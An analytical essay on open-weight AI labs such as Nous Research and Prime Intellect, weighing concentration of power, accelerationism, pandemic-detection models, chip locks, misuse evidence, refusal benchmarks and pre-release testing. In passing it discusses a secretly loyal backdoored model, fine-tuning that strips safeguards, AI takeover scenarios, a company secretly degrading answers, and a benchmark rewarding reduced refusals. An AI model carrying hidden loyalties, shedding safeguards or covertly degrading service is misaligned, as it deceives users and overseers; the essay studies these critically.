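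The labs' argument therefore depends on open release reducing the power of the largest companies and governments. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that technology is heading that way. In *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, he recalls the California hackers of the 1970s, who hoped that small, cheap machines would free people from the giant computers of companies like IBM. Personal computers partly fulfilled that hope. AI is developing in the opposite direction because scaling laws, the observed relationship between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, favor ever larger data centers. Barak worries that concentrated power "could be the 'default path'", but he thinks people can still choose another.

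*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that a few cloud companies control much of the infrastructure AI needs, and that their advantages grow over time. Weisser put more weight on the thousands of smaller data centers and the powerful graphics cards in people's homes. But he said that only a handful of sites have 100,000 or more chips. A site with 100,000 chips has nearly 200 times as many as the cluster that trained INTELLECT-3.

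Chips also matter after training, because they determine how many copies of a model someone can run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second. The human brain performs an estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so if AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-level copies. On the same assumptions, someone with a single H100 chip could run at most 80 copies, and possibly not even one. Even if both had the same weights, the company would have about a hundred million times as much AI labor.

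Open models spread some power, though with a delay. The cost of developing a leading model rises about 2.5-fold a year, according to the figures Davidson and colleagues use, while the computation needed to match a given level of performance falls about threefold. Less wealthy groups can therefore often reproduce a leading model's abilities within a year or two. More than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. A year-old model can protect its users' privacy, put pressure on prices and let outsiders do research without a company's permission. These benefits limit corporate power, but they would do little to stop a leading developer whose AI was rapidly improving itself.

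Prime Intellect now argues that reinforcement learning, a newer training method, has made the size of the largest clusters less important. In *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* (July 2026), the company writes that pre-training concentrated the most advanced AI in a handful of labs and that reinforcement learning "breaks that open". Its example is the finance company Ramp, which trained a 35-billion-parameter model that found answers in spreadsheets more accurately than Anthropic's Opus, a far more general model. Ramp no longer has to wait for a closed lab to improve a tool it needs, but a good spreadsheet model would not help it resist a company or government with superintelligence. Reinforcement learning also requires a model that somebody has already pre-trained.

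Counting the holders of AI can also overstate how widely power is spread. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a million copies of one to three AI systems, about ten "minds" would decide almost everything. This supports the labs' fear of a few closed companies, but it also applies to open models. Ten thousand people who run the same open model have copies of one system. They can usually retrain their copies more freely than a closed lab's customers can, but they may all inherit the same flaw. Davidson and colleagues consider a secretly loyal model designed to keep its loyalty through later training. If developers around the world built on such a model, its wide release would extend its maker's power.

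In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez argue that weak open models avoid the safety problem but leave power concentrated. An open model as good as the best closed ones might spread power, but nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on weights once they are public. The labs could reply that a model can be strong enough to reduce people's dependence on closed companies without being strong enough to cause a catastrophe. That may be true of many models, but such a model would probably be too weak to stop a company or government from seizing power, which is the danger Weisser and Nous fear most.

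### Positions between closed control and open release

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, agrees with the labs that concentrated power in AI is a risk, but he doesn't support openness no matter the risks. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he criticized an Anthropic policy that let the company secretly worsen its AI's answers when customers appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy, but Konwinski thought the real problem was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

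He also takes biological weapons and cyberattacks seriously. Since training a leading model now costs billions of dollars, he proposes a research commons that would give independent scientists large-scale computing and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He compares the commons to the early internet, which stayed open because people chose to make its basic protocols available to everyone.

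Konwinski's plan would let more independent experts find mistakes and challenge the companies without making dangerous models available to everyone. He admits that a commons could not match the largest labs' budgets. Its managers would also have to decide who could use it, and Nous would probably question why anyone should trust them to do so.

Asawa and Gonzalez want permanent public-interest institutions for a similar purpose. Trusted researchers could study the inside of a company's models under rules the company did not write. They compare this to medicine, where a company develops a drug but does not get the final say on whether it is safe. They also point out that even when governments kept nuclear weapons designs secret, independent scientists understood the physics well enough to warn the public and argue against official policy.

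Alex Chalmers is more skeptical about spreading the technology itself. In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Chalmers argues that changing who owns production does not decentralize it if the process requires centralization. The essay mainly replies to activists who want communities to own small, specialized AI models, but the point also applies to Prime Intellect's original plan for collective ownership. Contributors could jointly own a model and still be far behind a company with much more computing power.

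Chalmers would limit the companies at the point where people use AI. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, an insurer could charge more to doctors who ignore professional standards, and a public agency could decline to buy a system. The economist Elinor Ostrom found that fisheries and irrigation systems often lasted for centuries when their users made and enforced the rules and several overlapping bodies kept watch in case one failed. In Chalmers's view, people can remain free even when power is large, as long as it must answer to more than one authority.

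Professional bodies have interests of their own, and one reader of the essay objected that workers might call AI unsafe to protect their jobs. More seriously, these checks work only on a company that needs customers, licenses and insurance. The leaders in Davidson and colleagues' scenarios are dangerous because, with AI, they no longer need anyone's cooperation. Chalmers does not expect doctors and insurers to handle that kind of threat, and leaves governments, acting together where necessary, to secure the weights of the most advanced models and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

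## Accelerationism and defensive acceleration

Spreading AI widely is much safer if defenses are ready before attackers get it, so it matters which technologies people build first. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) would develop AI as fast as possible and let markets determine its uses. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration (d/acc), which would speed up technologies that protect people and decentralize power. Nous Research's writing is closer to e/acc, while Prime Intellect's chief executive endorses d/acc, but both labs differ from these philosophies in important ways.

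### The case for going faster

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X and later founded the computing company Extropic. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* describes e/acc as Verdon's response to "degrowth" movements and AI "doomers".

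In July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the latter also a pseudonym, explained their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument starts from physics and ends with policy:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it to preserve and copy the arrangement. Life and intelligence came from this process.
2. Companies and states compete for resources in a similar way. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whichever of them are most useful to civilization.
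3. This competition needs variety. According to Fisher's theorem in evolutionary biology, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members.
4. Central planners reduce variety, and they know too little about a chaotic system to steer it. If the people at the top are corrupt, the whole system suffers.
5. Society should therefore let markets work out what to do with a new technology, because too much regulation slows the growth of civilization.

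The labs share the fear of corrupt people at the top. But the premise about physics does not show what people should want. One reader of the post imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. The appeal to evolution has another problem, because selection improves a population by eliminating its less fit members. An economy can benefit from losing thousands of companies, but humanity has only one civilization and could not recover from a fatal experiment.

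That may matter less to Verdon than to most people. He and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and Verdon called himself a "post-humanist" who thinks intelligence must move into other materials to reach the stars. Someone with this view could see machines replacing humans as progress.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named both writers among his "patron saints", but he cared more about humans than they did. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that people would always be the masters of technology. He argued that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as disease and car crashes, and he called the deaths that would result from slowing it down "a form of murder". He dismissed "existential risk" as one of the names for a sixty-year campaign against technology. Andreessen's firm was still promoting these ideas in January 2026,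 when Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reposted their 2023 conversation about the manifesto.

Andreessen counted the deaths that a delay would cause but not those it might prevent. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it for a year would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, counting only people alive today. A delay might not reduce the risk, and could increase it if less careful developers caught up, but Andreessen would need to argue for that.

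### Buterin's alternative

Buterin responded to Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that delaying technology is extremely harmful, and described d/acc as a more selective kind of e/acc. But he thought AI was fundamentally different from earlier inventions because it is a new type of mind that could overtake humans. He wrote that a superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave no survivors.

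He also doubted that the pursuit of profit would lead to the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar power became cheap after decades of deliberate research and funding. These examples support his case for choosing a direction for technology, but they are less reassuring about extinction, because people had years to notice and respond to those problems and might not have that long with a hostile superintelligence.

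Buterin wanted more technologies that make defense easier without putting a powerful protector in charge. His examples include better indoor air, vaccines that any country can make, secure software, and Community Notes, Twitter's system for adding corrections that people across the political spectrum approve of. He argued that free societies last longer where defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that where attack is easy, people are more likely to fight constantly or submit to whoever is strongest. For superintelligence, he preferred tools that extend human thinking, eventually through brain-computer interfaces, over agents that act by themselves.

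Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's position is hard to place on a scale from slow to fast. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin on its podcast, reported that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a program inspired by his essay.

Both philosophies value technological progress, distrust central control and regard long delays as costly. They differ more sharply over AI:

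| Issue | Effective accelerationism | Defensive acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | As fast as possible | Fast for defensive technology, with more caution about superintelligence |
| Regulation | Markets adapt better than regulators | Liability for harm, and possibly an emergency limit on computing |
| Extinction risk | Andreessen dismisses the concern, and Verdon does not insist that intelligence stay biological | A real danger that justifies special care |
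| Technologies to favor | Whatever succeeds in the market | Those that help defenders more than attackers and do not concentrate power |

Buterin feared concentrated power but did not favor releasing every model. In 2023 he polled his followers and others online about what to do with advanced AI. In all nine polls, most respondents preferred delaying it for everyone by a decade to letting one group monopolize it. The samples were small, and the questions left out the option the labs prefer because they were based on the assumption that the technology was too dangerous to give to everyone. But the results show that someone can oppose a monopoly and still support a delay. Buterin also wondered whether people might support a ban on extremely advanced AI research if governments required all other models to be open source.

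In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) later criticized many people excited about decentralized AI for paying too little attention to defense. He argued that their approach might prevent one group from becoming a global dictatorship, but that if attacking remains easier than defending, there is still a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent control by promising protection. He also thought they had no good answer to the danger that AIs would take power from humans as a whole. He did not name a lab or reject decentralized AI altogether. Two months earlier, the program for his talk *The d/acc Vision* (2024) had listed decentralized AI among the themes of a d/acc event.

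### Where the labs fit

Nous Research has called itself "the AI accelerator company" on its website. The slogan may be a pun, since it sounds like e/acc and "AI accelerator" is also a common name for a chip that runs AI. It is unclear whether any founder of Nous or Prime Intellect has publicly accepted or rejected the e/acc label.

The company's 2024 essay is better evidence. Its warning about losing a cure for cancer resembles Andreessen's argument about preventable deaths, and Nous Research also wanted to ensure nobody could "veto technological progress". Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. By the same arithmetic, even if AI would cure cancer completely, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.13 percentage points.

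Nous did not adopt Verdon's post-humanism. Another of its slogans was "Artificial intelligence made human", and it described its mission as advancing human rights and freedoms. It also complained that alignment researchers neglect cryptography, and placed its hopes in cybersecurity systems that can strengthen themselves, an argument Buterin might welcome. However, the Hermes models and Hermes Agent are general-purpose products, useful for attack as well as defense. Nous also called restricting American AI while foreign adversaries might move ahead a national security threat. Buterin thought that if limits became necessary, they should apply equally to everyone.

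Prime Intellect has closer ties to d/acc. Buterin thanked Vincent Weisser for feedback on his 2023 essay, and the two worked together on Zuzalu, a gathering in Montenegro that year. In early 2025, Weisser told The Cognitive Revolution that accelerating defensive technology, democracy and decentralization was probably the path to the brightest future. He said this path excluded overregulation by governments, because only well-intentioned people follow the rules. Buterin also worries about bad regulation, but he treats some government action as part of d/acc, while Weisser mostly leaves it out.

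Weisser also cited the physicist David Deutsch, who writes about how knowledge grows. He agreed with Deutsch that regulating code or mathematics is naive and dangerous, and that the only way to deal with a problem is to solve it, which AI can help people do. Andreessen admires Deutsch too, but his list of patron saints is broad enough to include Adam Smith and Andy Warhol, so citing Deutsch is weak evidence that Weisser is an accelerationist. The argument leaves out time, because people who could eventually solve every problem may still fail to solve one before it kills them.

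### METAGENE-1

Prime Intellect's clearest attempt to practice d/acc is METAGENE-1, a model for analyzing genetic material in sewage. The company built it with the University of Southern California and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for early signs of pandemics (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, *METAGENE-1*, 2025). In an essay from the same month as the paper, Buterin imagines a future in which wastewater monitoring catches new diseases before they spread.

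Over six months, the observatory and researchers at the University of Missouri and the University of California, Irvine, collected wastewater from cities in California and Missouri. They sequenced more than 1.5 trillion base pairs, the letters of genetic code, in fragments mostly 100 to 300 letters long. A standard program classified 55 percent of the fragments as bacterial and 2 percent as viral, and could not identify 41 percent. A model that learns what sewage normally contains could therefore be useful even for fragments that match nothing in databases.

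METAGENE-1 has 7 billion parameters and a design similar to Meta's Llama 2. The team trained it to predict the next piece of a genetic sequence, as a language model predicts the next piece of text. They used 32 H100 chips and ordinary methods, so the project did not depend on decentralized training. Weisser estimated the computing cost at $20,000 to $30,000, which is plausible. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 1.6 × 10²² operations for this model's 370 billion tokens. At the efficiency Liu and colleagues report, that would take about two weeks and cost $22,000 to $33,000 at $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

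After training on only 1,600 examples for each of four datasets, METAGENE-1 averaged 93 at telling fragments of human-infecting viruses from other fragments, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best of the other models averaged 88. On a separate set of 28 general genetics tasks, METAGENE-1 had the top score on 13, while the next best model led on seven.

In another experiment, they measured how badly the model predicted 5,000 fragments each of sewage, human DNA, mouse DNA and random letters. They flagged any fragment it predicted badly enough as an anomaly. The method separated sewage from the other three well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed anomalies and false alarms) of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

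These results are promising, but they do not show that METAGENE-1 would detect a new pandemic. The virus test used fragments that matched known viruses in databases, and a new virus related to familiar ones might look much less unusual than random letters. False alarms are another problem because dangerous fragments are rare. If a system wrongly flagged 1 percent of a billion harmless fragments, scientists would have to sort through ten million false alarms. Liu and colleagues call the model an initial step and say specific uses will need further training.

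They also considered misuse before releasing the weights and concluded that the risk was minimal. The model can handle at most 512 tokens at a time, which at its average token length is about 2,300 base pairs, compared with about 30,000 for the virus that causes COVID-19. Nathan Labenz saw this limit as the key design decision and called the model "architecturally incapable of generating new pathogens".

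Liu and colleagues were more cautious. They first explain that the limit on sequence length is long enough for every sequence in their wastewater data, and only later say that it makes the model less suitable for designing sequences. Training on short fragments is a further safeguard, since it gave the model little opportunity to learn how a whole genome fits together. Their discussion of safety relies on these design features, and they do not report trying to misuse the model. Because the weights are public, other people can also modify the model.

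Liu and colleagues also promised to evaluate future versions thoroughly before releasing them, and said that such evaluations should inform whether to release larger models at all. Johannes Hagemann, a founder of Prime Intellect, co-wrote the paper, so he has endorsed the principle that a model's dangers can be a reason not to release it.

Little of the company's later work is defensive in Buterin's sense. INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 are general reasoning models, and its commercial tools help customers train models for their own purposes. In early 2025 Weisser also hoped to build a model of a living cell and an AI scientist that would work with human oversight. These could produce new medicines, but Labenz doubted that a general-purpose AI scientist would be as hard to misuse as METAGENE-1. Weisser mentioned one clearly defensive idea, a network that could eventually detect pathogens at millions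 of locations. Computing costs are not the main obstacle to more projects like METAGENE-1. The $130 million that Prime Intellect raised in 2026 would pay to train more than 4,000 models at METAGENE-1's price, although collecting and sequencing samples costs extra.

### An emergency slowdown

Buterin's 2025 essay also responds to AI safety critics who had told him that if superintelligence was only a few years away, building defenses would not be enough and people would also have to slow the dangerous work. He preferred to begin with liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. He also suggested making owners liable when an AI takes over their equipment and causes a catastrophe, to encourage them to secure it. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, a proposal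 that decentralized training could undermine.

One way to do this would be to design every new industrial AI chip to keep running only if it received signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them not affiliated with a military. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could stop a rival's machines and keep their own running. Consumer computers would be exempt.

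Decentralized training makes a slowdown harder mainly when enforcing it requires officials to find the computers. A lock inside the chip works wherever the chip is, so it would stop a network of H100s as easily as a large data center if every chip had one. Hagemann said that contributors to distributed training mostly need chips like the H100 because training takes a lot of memory, and that consumer graphics cards were more useful for generating training data.

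The main gaps would be older chips and exempt consumer hardware. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip has a lock. Chips without one would still provide an eighth of the total after three years, and their share would take almost seven years to fall to 1 percent. Normally those older chips would be scattered among many owners and hard to use together. Decentralized training could let their owners combine them for one large run, the kind of project a slowdown would be meant to prevent.

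Neither lab appears to have replied to this proposal. Weisser came closest. Within weeks of Buterin's essay, he said that governing AI through computing power made no sense now that decentralized training worked, "especially how it's done right now". He argued that regulation would push computing into countries that are harder to monitor. That objection applies less to a lock in every chip, but the plan would need chipmakers and rival governments to cooperate.

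Weisser's fear of a world government is probably a more serious objection. Since every chip would need all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's industrial AI. Buterin's rule that nobody gets an exemption makes it harder for anyone to use this power to their own advantage. But it also means a shutdown would stop defenders' chips, including any analyzing wastewater for signs of the next pandemic.

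## Misuse, open weights and what the labs do before release

Buterin's plan to lock industrial chips exempts consumer computers, and some open models already run on those. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* advertises a 36-billion-parameter model that fits in the memory of off-the-shelf graphics cards. The locks would not stop someone from misusing such a model at home.

The labs' leaders give four main reasons for thinking open release is safe enough: dangerous information is already available, tools are neutral and most users obey the law, closed models leak, and many outside testers find and fix flaws faster than one company can. Nous made most of these arguments in its 2024 essay, and Weisser added to them in his 2025 interview.

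### What a model adds to a search engine

Nous Research wrote that search engines, books and the AI of 2024 could already tell people how to make biological and other weapons. In its view, language models will no more produce bioterrorists than "celebrity cookbooks have created Michelin-star chefs".

The cookbook comparison is right that the risk depends on how much a model adds to what someone could already do without it, and that growing a virus, like cooking, takes practice as well as instructions. But a cookbook cannot answer questions about what went wrong or examine a photograph of the result. Nous also hoped that AI would help cure cancer, and a model that helps researchers that much could presumably help some people who intend harm. Both of Nous's claims could be true if AI mainly helps experts, but the main concern would then be misuse by trained biologists.

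Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

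Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong, and people who used them more did no better at growing cells.

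These results support the cookbook comparison, but less firmly than the main figures alone would. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

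The trial also left out much of what a real attack would involve. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, and no participant had to carry out a whole project. They tested only novices, so the results are weak evidence of how much AI would help an expert. They also warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because the technology is changing quickly.

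Newer models have given their developers more reason for concern. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which covers help with known kinds of weapons. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

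A company can treat a model as having reached a threshold without proof that the model is dangerous. Anthropic first activated its stronger protections in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts the lag between closed and open models at only six to twelve months. If that gap holds, open models will match Claude Opus 5.5 between about March and September 2027. Nous's argument was reasonable for the AI of 2024, but it will stop being true once models help attackers much more than a search engine does.

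### Neutral tools and lawful users

Besides its hammer, Nous gave the example of the internet, which people can use to watch puppy videos or to learn how to make a bomb. Weisser believes that only a tiny minority would misuse AI. By this argument, restricting open models would burden many lawful users to stop a few criminals, who might get around the restriction anyway.

Most countries let almost anyone buy a hammer or use the internet, but they control explosives and dangerous pathogens. Almost everyone who wants to buy those has a legitimate reason, but one buyer with bad intentions could kill many people. Whether a particular AI model is more like a hammer or a pathogen depends on what it can do, and someone has to test it to find out.

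AI models are also less neutral than hammers because their developers choose how they respond to requests. Nous Research demonstrated this when it trained an Alibaba model to reinforce Western values and measured the change with 803 prompts in seven categories (*Introducing Arete-27B*, 2026). Nous argued that leading labs have similar worldviews, and that AI agents built on them could all fail in the same way. That is a good reason to want models with different values. But a company that can choose its model's values can also choose how readily the model helps someone plan an attack, and it bears some responsibility for that choice.

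### Leaks

Nous Research called closed source a myth, citing 32,000 security breaches at US federal agencies in 2023 and incidents at three AI companies. Someone had hacked OpenAI's internal messaging system, Anthropic had notified customers of a data leak, and a Mistral model called Miqu had leaked. As Nous described them, only the Mistral incident involved the loss of a model.

Nous is right that nobody should rely on keeping a dangerous model secret forever. But theft usually gives far fewer people access to a model than publication does. A government that steals a rival's weights has good reason to keep them to itself.

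Even temporary secrecy can be useful. If a company's best model had a 20 percent chance of leaking to the public each year, it would still have about an even chance of staying secret for three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Defenders could use that time to fix software or prepare vaccines. The risk of leaks is also a reason to improve security at closed labs, though Nous argues as if that were nearly hopeless.

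The leak argument fits poorly with the labs' fear of concentrated power. If powerful models always leak, nobody can keep exclusive control of superintelligence for long. A company that can keep its models secret long enough to dominate everyone else can also keep them from most would-be attackers. The labs could reply that a company's power also comes from its chips, which do not leak, but then publishing weights would do less to spread that power.

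### Outside testers

Nous's comparison of open models with Linux has another weakness when people use a model to attack others. Owners of vulnerable computers install a Linux fix because it protects them, but attackers can keep using the old version of an open model after researchers make a new one that is less useful to them. A closed lab can replace the model for all its customers at once.

Outside testing is more useful for the next model than for the one being tested, because researchers who discover why a safeguard fails can help developers build a better one. They do not always need the weights of the most capable model for this.

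Nous also argued that familiarity with a technology protects people from its misuse. It wrote that doctored images would fool many more people if only Adobe and a few others had had the full version of Photoshop in 2012. This argument is persuasive for fake images and scams, because skeptical people are harder to deceive. But it does not apply to a biological attack, since knowing that AI can help design a pathogen does not protect people from infection.

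### What Hermes refuses

In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe RefusalBench, Nous's own test of how often models refuse requests. They identified 32 categories of requests that leading models usually refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which responses were refusals.

A model usually scores higher by answering than by refusing. Teknium and colleagues still want models to refuse in three categories, so they reversed the scoring for harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. They ran the test five times and averaged the results.

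| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 |

The lowest score belongs to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so a developer can release a model's weights without making it more compliant. Nous Research deliberately made its models more compliant. The download page for the smaller *Hermes 4 14B* lists "reduced refusal rates" among the improvements, and that version scored 74.3 with reasoning. Nous later announced that Hermes 4.3 had the best score of any popular model, open or closed.

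Unnecessary refusals are a problem. A novelist may need a convincing villain, and a security engineer may need to understand an attack to stop it. Teknium and colleagues complain that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added disclaimers even to clearly fictional role-play, while Hermes 4 stayed in character.

However, RefusalBench does not separate unnecessary refusals from sensible ones. Its categories are those that leading models tend to refuse, and every refusal outside the three exceptions lowers the score. Weapons and hacking are not among the exceptions, so a model would lose points for refusing any prompt about them. The total also combines the two kinds of scoring, so a high score does not by itself show that a model refuses requests to harm children.

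The benchmark also does not measure danger. A model may answer a question about weapons but get the answer wrong, as the models in the laboratory trial often did with genetic sequences. Refusals matter more as models become more knowledgeable. Nous Research has also published research on refusals in language models.

Users of Hermes Agent have even more responsibility. They choose which company's model it runs on, and therefore what it will refuse to do, and they decide what the program can access on their computers. Standard open-source licenses disclaim liability for damage the software causes. This fits Quesnelle's comparison of AI to a dog whose owner is responsible for its bites.

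It suits a user who can supervise the program, but supervision becomes difficult when the program does a lot of work by itself. In one project, Nous Research had Hermes Agent reorganize its own code with 1,393 subagents, or subordinate AI workers, over about nineteen hours of activity. The code, excluding tests, shrank by 34 percent, and the models cost roughly $19,300 to run. No single person could have checked every step as it happened. Someone who runs an open model privately also lacks the second safeguard that a closed model's company may provide by monitoring its use.

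### Tests before release

Refusals matter less if a developer knows that a model has no dangerous abilities. But the main text of the Hermes 4 report describes no test of whether the model could help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Teknium and colleagues compared Hermes 4 with other models on 18 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, reading and creative writing. The report lists RefusalBench under "Alignment", although the benchmark mostly rewards compliance.

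Prime Intellect reported no such test for INTELLECT-3 either. The company evaluated it on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge. It had trained the model on 29,300 difficult science problems, some of them in biology and chemistry, to improve its scientific ability, but did not report whether the model had also become better at anything dangerous. The company ran code that the model wrote during training in isolated environments so that it could not damage the host machines. This protected the training run, as the checks on INTELLECT-2's volunteers had.

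Later releases follow the same pattern. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* (2025) describes additional training in mathematics, coding and agentic tasks but doesn't mention tests for misuse, and neither does Nous's announcement of Hermes 4.3. No title in Nous's list of posts up to November 2026, or in Prime Intellect's list up to June 2026, refers to testing for biological, chemical or cyber risk. The closest is a Prime Intellect post on reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the intended task. METAGENE-1 remains the exception, since its developers at least discussed misuse before releasing it.

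The companies may have run tests without publishing them. Nous told readers that open source lets them "inspect and verify" instead of trusting a company, but outsiders cannot verify an unpublished test. Outsiders can test the weights themselves only after release, when everyone else has access to them too.

In the labs' defense, their models probably added little danger when they came out. Hermes 4 405B scored 70.6 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, while DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could already download, scored 78.1. Someone looking for scientific help would have had little reason to prefer Hermes, except that it refused less often. This defense will weaken if the labs reach their goal of matching the best closed models.

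Basic testing would also take little extra work. Developers can run WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark that uses harmless questions to measure knowledge related to biological threats, in much the same way as the tests they already use. A low score would be reassuring, and a high score would be a reason to investigate before release. It would not prove that the model was dangerous, because AI models can do much better on written questions than at helping novices in a laboratory.

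### Releases that nobody can take back

Discussing DeepSeek's R1, Labenz worried that later training could make a released model dangerous when nobody can withdraw it. Even thorough testing cannot rule this out. O'Brien and colleagues found that most existing safeguards in open models fail within several hundred steps of additional training.

The labs' own work shows that a model's refusal behavior depends heavily on later training. Meta and Nous each trained an assistant from the same base model, Llama 3.1 405B. On RefusalBench, Meta's assistant scored 21.7, and Nous's, the largest Hermes 4 model, scored 57.1 with reasoning.

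Later training affects a model's abilities too. Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 were trained from the same base model, which Z.ai had released. GLM-4.5-Air scored 82.0 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, and INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they scored 61.5 and 69.3. INTELLECT-3 did better on all six benchmarks, though by only about one point on GPQA Diamond. Prime Intellect wrote that performance was still improving when training ended, and INTELLECT-3.1 continued from there. If Z.ai had tested its finished model before release and found it just below some danger threshold, another company could still have trained the base model further and exceeded that threshold.

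Developers who release weights need a margin of safety, and they have to guess how large it should be. They cannot take the weights back, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still release it later if its fears prove unfounded. This is a strong reason for caution when a model is close to having dangerous abilities, but it matters little for models that are far from having them.

Nous and Weisser could answer that waiting can be irreversible too. If a few companies or governments use the delay to gain permanent control, publishing the weights afterward will not undo it. The disagreement is then over whether releasing or waiting is more likely to be a permanent mistake, and whether releasing a particular model would do much to prevent such control. For a model like INTELLECT-3, the risks of releasing and of waiting are probably both small.

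### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

It would be easier to release powerful models safely if they never learned the most dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, who work at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to build such a model by removing documents before pre-training. They used two checks:

1. A program searched every document for terms that suggest biological threats. More than 90 percent of documents passed and needed no further review.
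2. A small AI classifier examined the rest and rejected those it judged too closely related to the dangerous subject.

The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second check and removed everything that failed the first, about 8 percent of the pre-training documents. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, and compared them on WMDP-Bio questions. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they were not given a list of possible answers. They lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

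The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood.

That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker could go further. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many and that a few thousand more would cost little. They think finding good training material would be harder. WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on datasets and tests that contain only relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

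Filtering also did not stop models from using an answer when the researchers supplied a passage containing it. A second safeguard helped, but none of the defenses they tested withstood further training and supplied passages together. They note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model, which is close to Nous's argument about search engines. But a more capable model might explain how to combine many passages that a novice would not understand.

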